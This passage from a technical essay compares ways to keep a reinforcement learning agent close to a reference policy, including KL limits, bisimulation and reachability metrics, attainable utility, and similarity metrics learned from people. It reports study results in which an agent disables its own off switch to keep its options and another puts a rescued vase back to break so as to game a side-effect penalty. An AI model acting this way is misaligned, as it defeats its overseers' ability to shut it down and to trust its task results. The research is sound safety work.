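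As the errors become larger and rarer, the KL divergence approaches zero but the chi-squared divergence increases. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument shows that a small chi-squared divergence rules out a large gain from any error with finite variance. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' choice of chi-squared.

Despite the paper's title, the policies it describes need not do damage. If utility is light-tailed, a policy very close to the reference policy in KL has nearly the same expected utility, so the designer gets a high proxy reward but no benefit. But the theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity. If losses are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected loss at a KL divergence near zero. A KL limit therefore protects people only if very large losses are sufficiently rare under the reference policy. To check this, the designer has to know how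 large losses can be.

Current reward models may not have this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two of them, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for text that would maximize the larger model's score. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them. If the errors are light-tailed and also independent of utility, relaxing the KL penalty can raise utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues doubt that the errors are independent of utility in practice.

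### Values inside the reference policy

KL and chi-squared can still penalize breaking a cup more than moving it if the reference policy breaks cups less often than it moves them. Suppose the reference policy imitates a worker who puts the cup on the counter 10% of the time and breaks it once in 10,000 times. A policy that always puts the cup on the counter has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the reference, and one that always breaks it has a divergence of 9.2. KL ranks the two changes correctly because the worker tries not to break cups.

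The reference policies in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments contain this kind of knowledge. In the diabetes simulator, the policy imitates a controller that the simulator's designers tuned. In the pandemic simulator, it imitates strategies that governments used and others that researchers wrote by hand. For the tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues trained the policy on the true reward and then made 10% of its actions random.

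This is an advantage over a ground metric, because the worker only has to handle cups as usual, and neither the worker nor the designer has to put a number on the damage. A Wasserstein limit also needs a trustworthy reference policy, so a designer who uses KL or chi-squared needs the same demonstrations but makes one fewer judgment.

But people's care may not be enough. If the reference policy causes an accident with a small probability $q$, a chi-squared limit of $\delta$ lets a new policy cause it with probability up to about $\sqrt{q\delta}$. If the accident causes a loss of $\ell$ minutes, the expected loss can reach about $\ell\sqrt{q\delta}$. The loss from a fire is 10,000 times the loss from a broken cup, so the limit caps both expected losses at the same level only if fires are 100 million times rarer than broken cups under the reference policy. People who take care in proportion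 to the damage would make fires only 10,000 times rarer.

### The cost of novelty

An outcome can also be rare for reasons unrelated to harm. Suppose the owner of the kitchen buys a dishwasher after the worker's demonstrations. The reference policy never puts a cup in the dishwasher or in a hot oven, so a policy that does either has infinite KL and chi-squared divergence from it. If the designer gives each action a probability of one in a million under the reference policy, a policy that always uses the dishwasher and one that always uses the oven both have a KL divergence of 13.8.

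The guarantees have the same limitation. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that their bound cannot reflect an improvement that requires doing something the reference policy never does. In Liu and colleagues' method, the correlation doesn't constrain the reward where the reference policy never goes, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily low, and the method has to treat the dishwasher as a possible catastrophe.

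How much improvement this gives up depends on how good the familiar behaviour already is. The best penalties on occupancy measures achieved more than 80% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and diabetes simulators, but only about 21% in the pandemic simulator. The penalty may not be the only reason for the lower figure, since the proxy reward in the pandemic simulator also omits the political cost.

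With a Wasserstein distance, the robot could use the dishwasher if the designer set a small distance between the shelf and the dishwasher and a large one between the shelf and the oven. With KL or chi-squared, the designer can avoid choosing these distances only if the robot doesn't need to do anything new.

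## Metrics computed from a reward function or from the environment

A robot that has to do something new needs distances between outcomes, which a formula might supply. Bisimulation metrics calculate the distance between any two states from the reward function and the rules for how actions change states. Measures of reversibility use those rules but not the reward function. If either placed serious harms far from normal operation, the designer would have a suitable ground metric without judging how bad each harm is.

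### States that behave alike

Computer scientists developed bisimulation to decide whether two states of a process behave the same way. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. A planner can merge such states and solve a smaller problem. But even a tiny difference in reward or probability makes two states fail the test. Suppose a robot earns reward for keeping a vase intact. If it has a 10% chance of knocking the vase over from one position and a 10.1% chance from another, the two positions are not bisimilar.

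Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, which they first presented in 2004, replaced this test with a distance that shrinks as two states become more alike. In the version that Ferns and colleagues published in 2005, which also covers infinitely many states, the distance satisfies

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(s',a)|+c\,W_1(P_s^a,P_{s'}^a)\Big).$$

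Here $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P_s^a$ is the distribution of the next state, and $c$, a number between zero and one, is the weight given to the future. The Wasserstein distance uses $d$ as its ground metric, so $d$ appears on both sides. To solve the equation, one starts with all distances at zero and repeatedly replaces them with the values calculated from the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $c$, so there is exactly one solution.

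Ferns and colleagues also prove that if $c$ is at least the discount factor $\gamma$, then

$$|V^*(s)-V^*(s')|\le d(s,s'),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the highest expected total reward that any policy can earn from state $s$ onwards. This optimal value is therefore Lipschitz with $L=1$, and a limit on the Wasserstein distance between the final states of two policies also limits the loss of expected optimal value.

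### Rewards of 0 and 1

Take two absorbing states, which the robot can never leave. One pays 0 per step and the other pays 1, and both $\gamma$ and $c$ are 0.9. Each state leads only to itself, so the Wasserstein distance between the next states is again $d$, and the equation becomes

$$d=1+0.9\,d,$$

which gives $d=10$. The successive rounds give 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, approaching 10. The first state has a value of 0 and the second a value of $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=10$, so the distance equals the gap in value.

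The distance can also exceed the gap in value. Suppose two states each have a left and a right button. In one state, the left button gives a reward of 1 per step and the right button gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. Both states are worth 10, so the gap is zero, but the distance between them is 10 because the formula compares the same button in both states. This makes a limit on the distance stricter than necessary, but no less safe.

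If the reward expressed the owner's actual losses, the result would be an excellent ground metric for the kitchen, and the designer wouldn't have to work out $L$. Suppose the cup stays wherever the robot leaves it, and the owner loses 0.1 minutes per step if it is on the counter and 60 minutes per step if it is broken. With $\gamma=0.9$, these add up to the same losses as before, 1 and 600 minutes, which are also the distances from the shelf. A limit of 6 then lets the robot use the counter every time but break the cup in at most 1% of cases.

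### A reward that ignores the cup

A designer who had this reward function could train the robot on it directly. Designers turn to conservatism because they only have a proxy reward. Suppose the proxy counts delivered boxes, and the cup never gets in the way of a box. Every action then earns the same reward, now and later, whether the cup is whole or broken. The distance between the two states is therefore 0, so the robot can break the cup every time, however tight the limit is.

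The metric assigns a harm a positive distance only if the harm affects the proxy, so it fails in the same cases as the proxy, which are the cases where the designer needed protection. The environment alone cannot fix this, because all states are bisimilar if no action earns a reward. If the robot earned one point per step for serving tea in the cup, the broken cup would be 10 away from the whole one, but a broken paper cup that served the same purpose would be just as far from a whole paper cup.

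Ferns and colleagues also bound how much an error in the reward can distort the metric. If two reward functions differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and the environment is the same, their distances differ by at most $2\varepsilon/(1-c)$, or $20\varepsilon$ with $c=0.9$. This bound is small if the proxy is nearly right everywhere, but a single forgotten harm can make the metric useless even if the proxy is otherwise accurate. For example, a proxy that leaves out the broken cup is wrong by 60 minutes per step, so the bound is 1,200 minutes, and the actual error in the distance is 600.

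A designer could use less of the reward function, taking only the highest and lowest possible rewards. Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, point out that putting every pair of states at the same distance, $(R_{\max}-R_{\min})/(1-\gamma)$, also bounds differences in value, but they call this metric uninformative. Under it, the Wasserstein distance is a multiple of total variation.

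### Cheaper calculations and comparisons between environments

Reinforcement learning researchers mainly use bisimulation metrics for a different purpose, which is to guide how an agent's neural network represents states. Castro and colleagues explain that an agent learns faster if its network represents states with similar values in similar ways, and that a metric bounding differences in value can guide the network to do this. A metric built from the training reward suits this purpose well.

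The exact metric takes a lot of computation because each round must find an optimal transport plan for every action and every pair of states. A variant called MICo needs less computation because it skips this search and uses a plan in which the destination is independent of the starting point. The resulting distance still bounds differences in value under a given policy, although a state can be at a positive distance from itself. The version that agents learn in practice subtracts these self-distances and no longer satisfies the bound, but Castro and colleagues prove a replacement bound with an extra term. A designer who used this learned metric to set a safety limit would have to allow for that term.

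Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend the metric to states in two environments. They use the same equation, but take the reward and next states for $s$ from one environment and those for $s'$ from the other. They prove that the result is symmetric, satisfies a triangle inequality across three environments and bounds the difference in optimal value. One use is to predict how well a policy trained in a simulator will do in the real world. With $\gamma=0.9$, a policy that is optimal in the simulator can lose up to 20 times the largest distance between a real state and the simulated state that stands in for it.

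One could also apply the generalised metric to a single kitchen with two reward functions, the proxy and the owner's true losses. The distance between the broken-cup state under the proxy and the same state under the true losses would be $60/(1-0.9)=600$, which is the harm the proxy leaves out. The designer needs this number, but calculating it requires the true losses as an input.

### The time it takes to undo a change

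Whether a robot can undo a change depends on the environment and not on any reward. A robot can carry a cup back from the counter, but it can't mend a broken one. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most one. Reachability is one if the agent is already there and zero if it can never get there. If $x$ is what the reference policy produces and $y$ is what the new policy produces, the difficulty of undoing the change is $1-R(y;x)$.

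Suppose carrying the cup back takes five steps and $\gamma_r$ is 0.99. The distance from the shelf is $1-0.99^5\approx0.05$ for the cup on the counter and 1 for the broken cup, about 20 times as far. The ratio reaches the required 100 when $\gamma_r$ is about 0.998. With $\gamma_r=1$, only permanent changes have a nonzero distance, so a limit of 0.01 lets the robot use the counter freely but break the cup in at most 1% of cases.

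These distances don't depend on any judgment about cups, so reversibility is the best candidate so far for a value-free ground metric. But the designer still needs to know about the owner's losses to choose a limit of 0.01.

The measure is not symmetric, because breaking a cup takes one step and mending it takes forever. With $\gamma_r=0.99$, breaking a cup that the reference policy leaves whole counts as 1, while mending one that it leaves broken counts as 0.01. The designer could restore symmetry by using the larger number in both directions, but mending would then count as much as breaking. Keeping the asymmetry seems better. One can still calculate the minimum-cost transport plan when costs depend on direction, and the proof that its cost limits the loss of utility does not require symmetry.

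A more serious weakness is that every permanent change has the same distance. Krakovna and colleagues point out that breaking one vase counts as much as breaking a hundred. In one of their test grids, an agent has to push a box out of its way, either to the right or down into a corner where it can't be retrieved. Both pushes make the exact starting state unreachable, because an agent that pushes the box back from the right ends up on the other side of it. Agents with this penalty took the shorter path and pushed the box into the corner.

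Reachability also counts the steps needed to undo a change but not what they cost. If a robot can replace a broken cup in one step by spending the owner's savings, the states before and after the breakage are almost no distance apart. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such costs, but that would make the metric depend on a reward function again.

### Counting the states that a change puts out of reach

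Relative reachability solves the problem with the box by averaging the loss of reachability over all states. Once the box is in a corner, the agent can't reach any state in which the box is elsewhere, so pushing it there gets the larger penalty. Agents with this penalty took the slightly longer, safe path.

For independent objects, however, the measure soon stops growing. Suppose a shelf holds ten cups, each of which is either whole or broken, and the robot cannot mend any of them. There are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ states, and with $\gamma_r=1$, breaking $k$ cups puts a share of

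$$1-2^{-k}$$

of them out of reach. The first breakage costs 0.5, and breaking all ten costs 0.999. A robot that has already broken one cup can therefore break the other nine for less than the first one cost. Taking the logarithm of the share of states that remain would make the distance proportional to the number of broken cups, but a broken cup would still count for as much as any other object that the robot can ruin.

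### Values for a set of other goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of goals. As a distance between states, it is

$$d(s,s')=\frac1N\sum_{r}|V_r(s)-V_r(s')|,$$

where $V_r(s)$ is the most that the agent could earn from state $s$ onwards if it pursued goal $r$, and $N$ is the number of goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, describe their penalty as a distance in a space that has one axis for each goal. This distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, so a designer can use it as a ground metric, except that two different states may be at distance zero.

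This metric uses $N$ goals and needs only one of them to be correct, whereas a bisimulation metric depends on a single reward function being correct. The correct goal's attainable value then differs between two states by at most $N$ times their distance, so it is Lipschitz with $L=N$. With 30 goals, a Wasserstein limit of $\delta$ lets the agent's ability to achieve the correct goal fall by at most $30\delta$ on average. There is no such guarantee if the correct goal is not among the $N$ goals.

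The distance measures what the agent could still achieve later, because Turner and colleagues expect designers to notice mistakes and correct the reward function. They want the agent to be able to do the right thing after the correction. The distance therefore leaves out temporary harm that doesn't limit the agent's later options, such as the noise of a robot vacuuming at three in the morning.

### Gains as well as losses

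Relative reachability counts only losses, so a change that makes more states reachable incurs no penalty. This seems right for mending a cup, but it also applies to a robot that disables its own off switch. A robot can achieve hardly anything while it is off, so avoiding shutdown gives it more options under almost every goal. Turner and colleagues therefore penalize gains as well as losses. In their tests, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while an otherwise identical agent penalized for both left it alone.

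Krakovna and colleagues warn that counting gains can discourage improvements. It also caused a problem in their test of an agent that earned a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell off the end and broke. The penalty compared the result with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. With every penalty that counted both gains and losses, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke. When the penalty counted only losses and $\gamma_r$ was one, the agent left the vase off the belt, because removing it was reversible and so incurred no penalty.

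Branching off from the agent's latest action instead of from the start removes this incentive. But a Wasserstein distance between the final states of two policies compares the results of following each policy from the start. If the reference policy lets vases fall off the belt, then under a symmetric ground metric a robot could reduce its distance from that policy by letting a vase it had rescued break.

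### A cup, a leaf and a private file

To compare the measures, suppose a description of the home records whether the cup is whole, whether a fallen leaf on the doorstep is intact, and whether a neighbour's computer holds a copy of the owner's medical file. The robot can't repair the cup or the leaf, but it can delete the copy in one step. These three facts give eight states, and at first the robot can reach all of them.

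For attainable utility, suppose each goal gives every state a random reward between zero and one, as in Turner and colleagues' experiments, and the robot discounts future rewards so little that the time it takes to reach a state hardly matters. For each goal, it can then go to the best reachable state and stay there. The highest of eight random rewards is 8/9 on average and the highest of four is 4/5, so losing half of the eight states lowers the average reward by about 0.089 per step.

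| Change | Steps to undo | States lost | Average loss over random goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken cup | Impossible | 50% | 0.089 |
| Trodden leaf | Impossible | 50% | 0.089 |
| Copied file | 1 | 0% | 0 |

None of these measures distinguishes the cup, which took ten hours to make, from a leaf that nobody will miss, so a limit that protects the cup also keeps the robot from stepping on leaves. A Wasserstein distance reduces this problem if the reference policy also steps on leaves, because only differences in probability between the two policies count. For the same reason, a robot that imitates a cook can break eggs for an omelette, even though nobody can put them back together.

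The copied file is the worse error, because it might harm the owner most and yet has almost no distance. The designer could add a fourth fact, whether the neighbour has read the file. The robot can't make the neighbour forget, so once the neighbour has read it, half of the states are out of reach, and the breach counts as much as the cup. But to add this fact, the designer has to think of privacy as something a robot could violate. If the description instead covered everything anyone had read, a neighbour learning the football results would count as much as the breach.

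### How finely to describe the kitchen

The cup raises a similar problem. If the description records only that a white cup is on the shelf, a robot can undo the breakage by ordering another white cup. The owner has lost a handmade cup, but the kitchen matches its original description. If the description includes every scratch and crumb, the robot can't undo anything, because even carrying a cup to the counter and back leaves a new scratch.

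Suppose $\gamma_r=1$. If the state description is so coarse that the robot can restore everything, all distances are zero and no limit on the Wasserstein distance protects anything. If the description is so fine that no state ever recurs, all distances between distinct states are one and the Wasserstein distance equals total variation. Reversibility therefore provides a useful metric only when the description includes the differences that matter and leaves out those that don't.

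Lindner and colleagues discuss this problem for impact measures. They agree with earlier work that the features should not be too fine, so a system that forecasts demand for an online shop, for example, should not model each customer separately. But they see two obstacles. First, in a chaotic environment, small disturbances can grow until they affect even coarse features such as the weather. Second, a capable system may need fine features to predict the effects of its actions, and may learn them by itself. In that case, the designer no longer controls the level of detail.

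Comparing probabilities helps with the first obstacle, as it did with the butterfly and the hurricane, but new behaviour also leaves regular traces. A robot that always puts the cup on the counter wears a ring into the surface that the reference policy never makes. In a fine-grained description of the environment, that ring is as permanent as a broken cup.

Choosing the level of detail requires knowing less about people's values than setting every distance does. The designer has to decide whether a replacement cup is as good as the original, but not how many minutes of work the difference is worth. An owner can easily say whether the replacement cup is as good, but someone has to ask the same question about everything the robot might replace, restore or copy.

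### Whether most goals need the same options

Defenders of these measures can accept that the measures don't distinguish a cup from a leaf and still argue that they protect what matters most to people. Turner and colleagues argue that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others. For example, damage to expensive factory equipment interferes with every product people might make with it. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals will therefore often preserve its ability to achieve the correct one, even if nobody knows what that is.

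They tested this in five small grid worlds with side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. An ordinary agent caused the side effect in three of the five. An agent that planned ahead with the attainable utility penalty avoided it in all five, and completed its task wherever it could do so while staying correctable. The goals were random, and a simpler version of the agent needed only five to behave well in most of the grids. If goals had little in common, it would probably take a very large number of random goals to find one that penalised the side effect.

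A calculation with random goals supports the argument for large losses. Suppose the description covers ten objects that a robot can destroy but not repair. Destroying one lowers the average attainable value by about 0.001 per step, because for most goals another state is nearly as good as the one lost. A fire that destroys all ten lowers that value by about 0.5, roughly 500 times as much. Under relative reachability, the fire is only twice as far away as the loss of one object. Attainable utility can therefore place a catastrophe far from a minor accident without information about what people value.

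The factor of 500 depends on how many objects the description includes, and it roughly doubles with each one added. The fire above the stove cost the owner 10,000 times as much as the broken cup, and the description would need about 15 objects to produce that ratio. The metric therefore changes enormously depending on whether a bookcase counts as one object or as 40 books, and nothing in the environment determines which count is correct. This question does not come up in the grid worlds because they contain only a few objects. None of them includes a harmless permanent change like the trodden leaf.

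The argument also concerns the agent's options, which may differ from people's. A robot that locks the owner out of the kitchen and keeps the key can still reach every state and pursue every goal. Copying the medical file doesn't take any options from the robot either. The fact that most goals need the same options doesn't help with these harms, because the robot loses no options.

Designers can improve the metric by choosing the goals. Turner and colleagues speculate that an agent that can't observe everything would need a small set of "somewhat task-relevant" goals. They imagine training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean and then to make widgets, and keeping its estimates of how well it could still do each task. The robot would then incur a penalty for interfering with vases, cleanliness or equipment, without a separate rule for each side effect. In the home example, adding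 a goal of serving tea in the handmade cup would increase the distance to the broken cup but not to the leaf.

The designer of such a list uses knowledge of the owner's values to include tea and omit leaves, but naming activities requires less of that knowledge than estimating losses does. Human feedback could also supply the state weights that Krakovna proposed for relative reachability.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the values of the goals with arbitrary scoring functions. It also adjusts the penalty's weight while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The designer no longer has to guess the weight, but someone still has to choose the scoring functions and decide which outcomes are undesirable.

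## Metrics learned from human judgments of similarity

Measures computed from the environment alone can count breaking a handmade cup as no bigger a change than stepping on a leaf, although the cup's owner could say at once which loss matters more. A designer could instead follow Vaniver's suggestion and ask people how different two situations are, then fit a ground metric to their answers. Nobody would have to write down a utility function, though the answers might still depend on what people value.

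### Fitting distances to answers

A designer can ask for a number, such as how different a broken cup is from a whole one on a scale from 0 to 100, or for a comparison. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, chose comparisons because people are better at relative judgments of similarity than at numerical ones. They show a person three robot trajectories and ask which two are most alike. A neural network $\phi$ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the distance between two trajectories is

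$$d(x,y)=\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|^2.$$

If the person picks $x$ and $y$ and leaves out $z$, the network incurs the loss

$$\max\big(d(x,y)-d(x,z)+m,\,0\big)+\max\big(d(x,y)-d(y,z)+m,\,0\big),$$

where $m$ is a fixed margin. Training lowers the total loss over all answers. An answer stops contributing once the odd one out is at least $m$ further from each of the other two than they are from each other. (Squared distances can break the triangle inequality, so a designer who needs a ground metric would take their square roots, which keeps the order.)

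Suppose the owner of the kitchen compares the cup on the shelf, the cup on the counter and the broken cup, and says the broken cup is the odd one out. If the network's distances start at the values in centimetres (100, 40 and 107.7) and the margin is 10, the loss is $70+2.3=72.3$. The loss reaches zero when the broken cup is 110 from both of the others. The broken cup is then only 1.1 times as far from the shelf as the counter is, while the designer needed a factor of 100, because the owner's answer determines which distance is larger but not by how much.

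Disagreement between answers can provide some information about size. Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, assume that a person judges $y$ to be closer to $x$ than $z$ is with probability

$$\frac{e^{-d(x,y)}}{e^{-d(x,y)}+e^{-d(x,z)}}.$$

If 90% of answers put a cup on the counter closer to a cup on the shelf than a chipped cup is, the two distances differ by $\log 9\approx2.2$. If all the answers agree, we can infer only that the difference is large. Nearly everyone would put a broken cup further from normal than a moved one, and a fire further than either, so we could learn the right order from these answers, but not that the loss from a fire is 10,000 times the loss from a broken cup.

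### Similarity questions about a robot arm

Bobu, Rohin Shah and colleagues wanted to learn which features of behaviour matter to people without learning their preferences. A person may want a robot to carry a favourite mug close to the table in case it slips, and on another day want the robot to stay high above a steaming meal. Height above the table matters in both cases, even though the preference changes.

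The simulated tests used a small grid and a robot arm, each with four relevant features. A simulated person picked the two trajectories whose features were closest. With 1,000 answers, the network predicted the true features better than networks trained on preferences or without human data, and it was a better starting point for learning new preferences. For the arm, where each trajectory consists of 2,037 numbers, 100 answers were too few.

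Ten people, most with a technical background, then answered 100 similarity questions each about the arm. Only two features mattered, height above the table and distance from a laptop. A network trained on all 1,000 answers was twice as predictive of these features as a random network. Training on similarity answers also helped to predict people's preferences, even when Bobu and colleagues left out the answers of the person whose preferences they were predicting. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation.

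The researchers had described both features to the participants, who therefore did not have to discover what mattered. Some found it hard to answer when the features conflicted, for example when one pair of trajectories matched in height and another in distance from the laptop. They then had to decide which feature mattered more, and Bobu and colleagues concede that similarity questions may not be entirely independent of preferences. A ground metric depends on these same decisions, since it has to weigh the distance of a broken cup in the right place against that of a whole cup in the wrong place.

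### A transport distance between videos

Tian and colleagues come closest to fitting the ground metric of a Wasserstein distance to human answers. Their robots learn from camera images, and they compare two videos by the optimal transport distance between their frames. A vision network determines how far apart two frames are. The researchers use people's answers to adjust this network, then reward the robot when videos of its behaviour are close to videos of preferred behaviour.

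An earlier paper on the method, *What Matters to You?* (2023), shows why the adjustment matters. A rival method also used optimal transport, but its vision network had learned only to measure progress towards a goal. The reward rose when the robot pushed one object towards the goal, even though the user did not want objects moved that way.

In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, a robot should pick up a bag of chips by its edges instead of squeezing the middle. They used 20 human rankings to adjust the distance, then used it to generate many more rankings automatically. Across three tasks with real robots, this method needed a fifth as much human data as the usual approach. The reduction matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

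However, the people in this study ranked videos by what Tian and colleagues call "preference-based" similarity. If someone prefers video A to video B and video B to video C, then B counts as more similar to A than C does. The experiment therefore suggests that a few answers can be enough to learn a metric that captures what people want, but those answers were already value judgments.

### Individual fairness

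Research on fair classification has a longer record of trying to obtain such a metric. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, proposed that a system that decides about people, for example by granting loans, should treat similar people similarly. If $M(x)$ is the distribution of outcomes for person $x$, their condition is

$$D\big(M(x),M(y)\big)\le d(x,y)$$

for every two people, where $D$ measures the difference in treatment and $d$ is a metric designed for the task. If two college applicants are at distance 0.01 and the system admits one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.7, the difference of 0.2 breaks the condition.

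This is the same Lipschitz condition as the one on utility functions, with people in place of outcomes and their treatment in place of utility. Dwork and colleagues prove that if $D$ is total variation and no two people are more than one apart, the largest gap in acceptance rates that the condition allows between two groups equals the Wasserstein distance between them. Suppose there are two kinds of applicant, 0.5 apart, and the first kind makes up 80% of one group and 50% of the other. Turning one group into the other means moving 30% of it by 0.5, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.15 and acceptance rates can differ by at most 15 percentage points.

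Dwork and colleagues call their approach normative and don't claim that the metric is free of values. They expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply the metric, which they think should be public and open to revision. They consider it one of the most challenging parts of their framework to justify the assumption that such a metric is available. But the metric doesn't have to contain a goal. If it measures similarity in creditworthiness, one lender can use it to look for customers with good credit and another to look for customers with poor credit.

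### Fleisher's objections

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, the philosopher Will Fleisher (2021) raises four objections to this approach. The most important for ground metrics is that nobody can build the metric without first making moral judgments. Fleisher compares two universities that use software to select students who will succeed. At the first, the software prefers white applicants, and its predictions are accurate because racism at the university and in the job market holds Black students back. The second adds points to Black applicants' test scores because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to test preparation.

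For each university, there is a metric under which the software treats similar applicants alike. The metric for the second university would put a white applicant with a score of 1,400 close to a Black applicant with 1,250. To accept one metric and reject the other, people have to judge which uses of race are fair, and the concept of similarity does not help them do so. The same problem arises in the kitchen example, where "alike" can refer to position or to usefulness to the owner.

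Fleisher concludes that the condition cannot define fairness, but he finds it promising as a way to collect moral judgments that people have already made. A distance limit could similarly hold a robot to the owner's judgments about cups and fires, if someone had obtained them.

Fleisher's second objection is that the people who judge similarity may be biased. Averaging over many people removes random errors but not errors they share. If everyone compares kitchens by how they look, the metric will treat a kitchen with a gas leak as similar to a safe one, however many people are asked. He recommends combining the metric with statistical comparisons between groups, which can reveal biases it has inherited. For a robot, the equivalent would be a safeguard that does not depend on human judgments of similarity, such as a gas detector.

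A third objection is that similar treatment doesn't guarantee fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats them all alike, but those who could have succeeded have reason to complain. Similarly, a perfect copy of a harmful reference policy is at distance zero from it under any metric, yet is just as harmful. The objection has less force for policies, because conservatism explicitly depends on a trustworthy reference policy.

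Finally, Fleisher argues that some values have no common measure. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has done charity work, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then raises her test score by 20 points, and the committee still cannot choose. If being undecided means that both are equally far from the ideal student, then Bridget is as far away as Claire was before the new score and as Claire is now. But the new score moved Claire closer to the ideal, so no assignment of distances fits the committee's judgments.

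A distance limit can handle this better than a fairness condition. If an owner can't say how losing a family photograph compares with losing a cup, the designer can compute each pair's distance under every weighing that seems reasonable and use the largest. The result is still a metric, and any utility function that was Lipschitz under one of the original metrics is Lipschitz under the new one with the same constant. The limit becomes more restrictive, but nobody has to decide how the two losses compare.

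### An arbiter with few questions

Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, sets out how to get a metric from a "human fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who has no explicit biases and knows who is similar to whom for the task. The arbiter doesn't have to describe the metric. Numerical questions are hard to answer consistently, so Ilvento's method mostly uses comparisons:

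1. Choose one person as a representative.
2. Sort everyone else by distance from the representative, using questions such as "Is she more like B or C?"
3. Ask for the numerical distance of the first and last person in the sorted list.
4. If the two numbers differ by more than a tolerance $\alpha$, split the list in half and repeat step 3 for each half. Otherwise give everyone in the list the distance of the first person.

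For 1,000 people, sorting takes roughly 10,000 comparisons, while asking directly about every pair would take nearly 500,000 questions. The number of numerical questions grows with $1/\alpha$ or with the logarithm of the number of people, whichever is larger.

This method suits a distance limit well. If the reference policy always leaves the cup on the shelf, only distances from that outcome matter, so the designer can use it as the only representative. Ilvento needs several representatives to get useful distances between the people who are not representatives.

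The tolerance causes trouble, however, because losses in the kitchen vary so widely. Ilvento's distances lie between zero and one. If they are proportional to losses and the fire is at 1, the broken cup should be at 0.0001. With a tolerance of 0.01, the method could put the cup at zero, and then no limit would protect it.

Ilvento also idealises the arbiter, assuming that there is only one or that all of them agree, and that their judgments are consistent and never change. A more lenient version of the model allows some error in the arbiter's numerical answers and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to decide. Ilvento expects arbiters to find comparisons much easier than numerical questions but does not test this on people.

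### Errors in opposite directions

Ilvento deliberately rounds distances down. This is safe in the fairness condition, because a shorter distance between two people requires more equal treatment. In a distance limit, however, a shorter distance lets the robot make a change more often, so a designer who adapted Ilvento's method would have to round up to be safe. In the example above, the broken cup could then be placed at 0.01, a hundred times further away than necessary, and the robot would be correspondingly less free to do anything that risked breaking it.

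The same reversal applies to a result about descriptions with many features. In *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, Räz (2023) considers a description detailed enough to distinguish any two people, for example by their DNA, and a metric that puts every two people at distance one. Every system then meets the fairness condition, because no two treatments can differ by more than one. More generally, if the metric gives weight to the many features that set individuals apart, the condition hardly constrains how a system treats them.

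| Metric | Fairness condition | Distance limit |
|---|---|---|
| All distances are zero | Everyone must get the same treatment | The policy can do anything |
| All different pairs are at distance one | Any treatment is allowed | The limit applies to total variation |

So Räz's conclusion doesn't fully carry over to policies. Extra features weaken protection against unfairness, but they make a limit on the distance between policies stricter, because a robot that leaves a ring on the counter then counts as having changed something. In both fields, someone still has to decide which features to leave out, and two studies tried to base such decisions on people's judgments.

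### Ratings of 200 defendants

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, used data on people arrested in Florida. COMPAS is a tool that helps American judges decide on bail by predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers recruited people who said they had served on a jury, and 20 passed the quality checks. Each saw the demographic details and criminal history of 200 defendants, rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to reoffend, and said whether to grant bail.

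Wang and colleagues turned the ratings into comparisons, counting two defendants with similar ratings as more alike than either was to a third with a very different rating. They fitted metrics to 140 defendants and tested them on the other 60. The fitted metrics matched the comparisons clearly better than Euclidean distance did, but predicted ratings only slightly better.

The metric in this study reflects how dangerous participants thought people were. Participants were not asked about similarity or fairness, and their predictions of reoffending were right only 62.4% of the time. Their bail decisions suggest that people who agree about a risk can still disagree about whether it is acceptable, which a metric fitted to the risk ratings does not capture. For defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, participants granted bail in 18.9% of cases on average, but one did so in 76.5% of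 cases and others never did.

### Whether to count race, sex and age

Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, asked 234 participants directly about fairness. They selected 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland with similar criminal histories. In each pair, a prediction model had classed one defendant as low-risk and the other as high-risk, and participants judged whether this difference was fair. One group saw only the criminal histories, and three other groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age.

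If two people are nearly identical under a metric but participants find it fair to treat them differently, the metric is flawed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore planned to reject a feature if showing it to participants led to significantly more "fair" answers.

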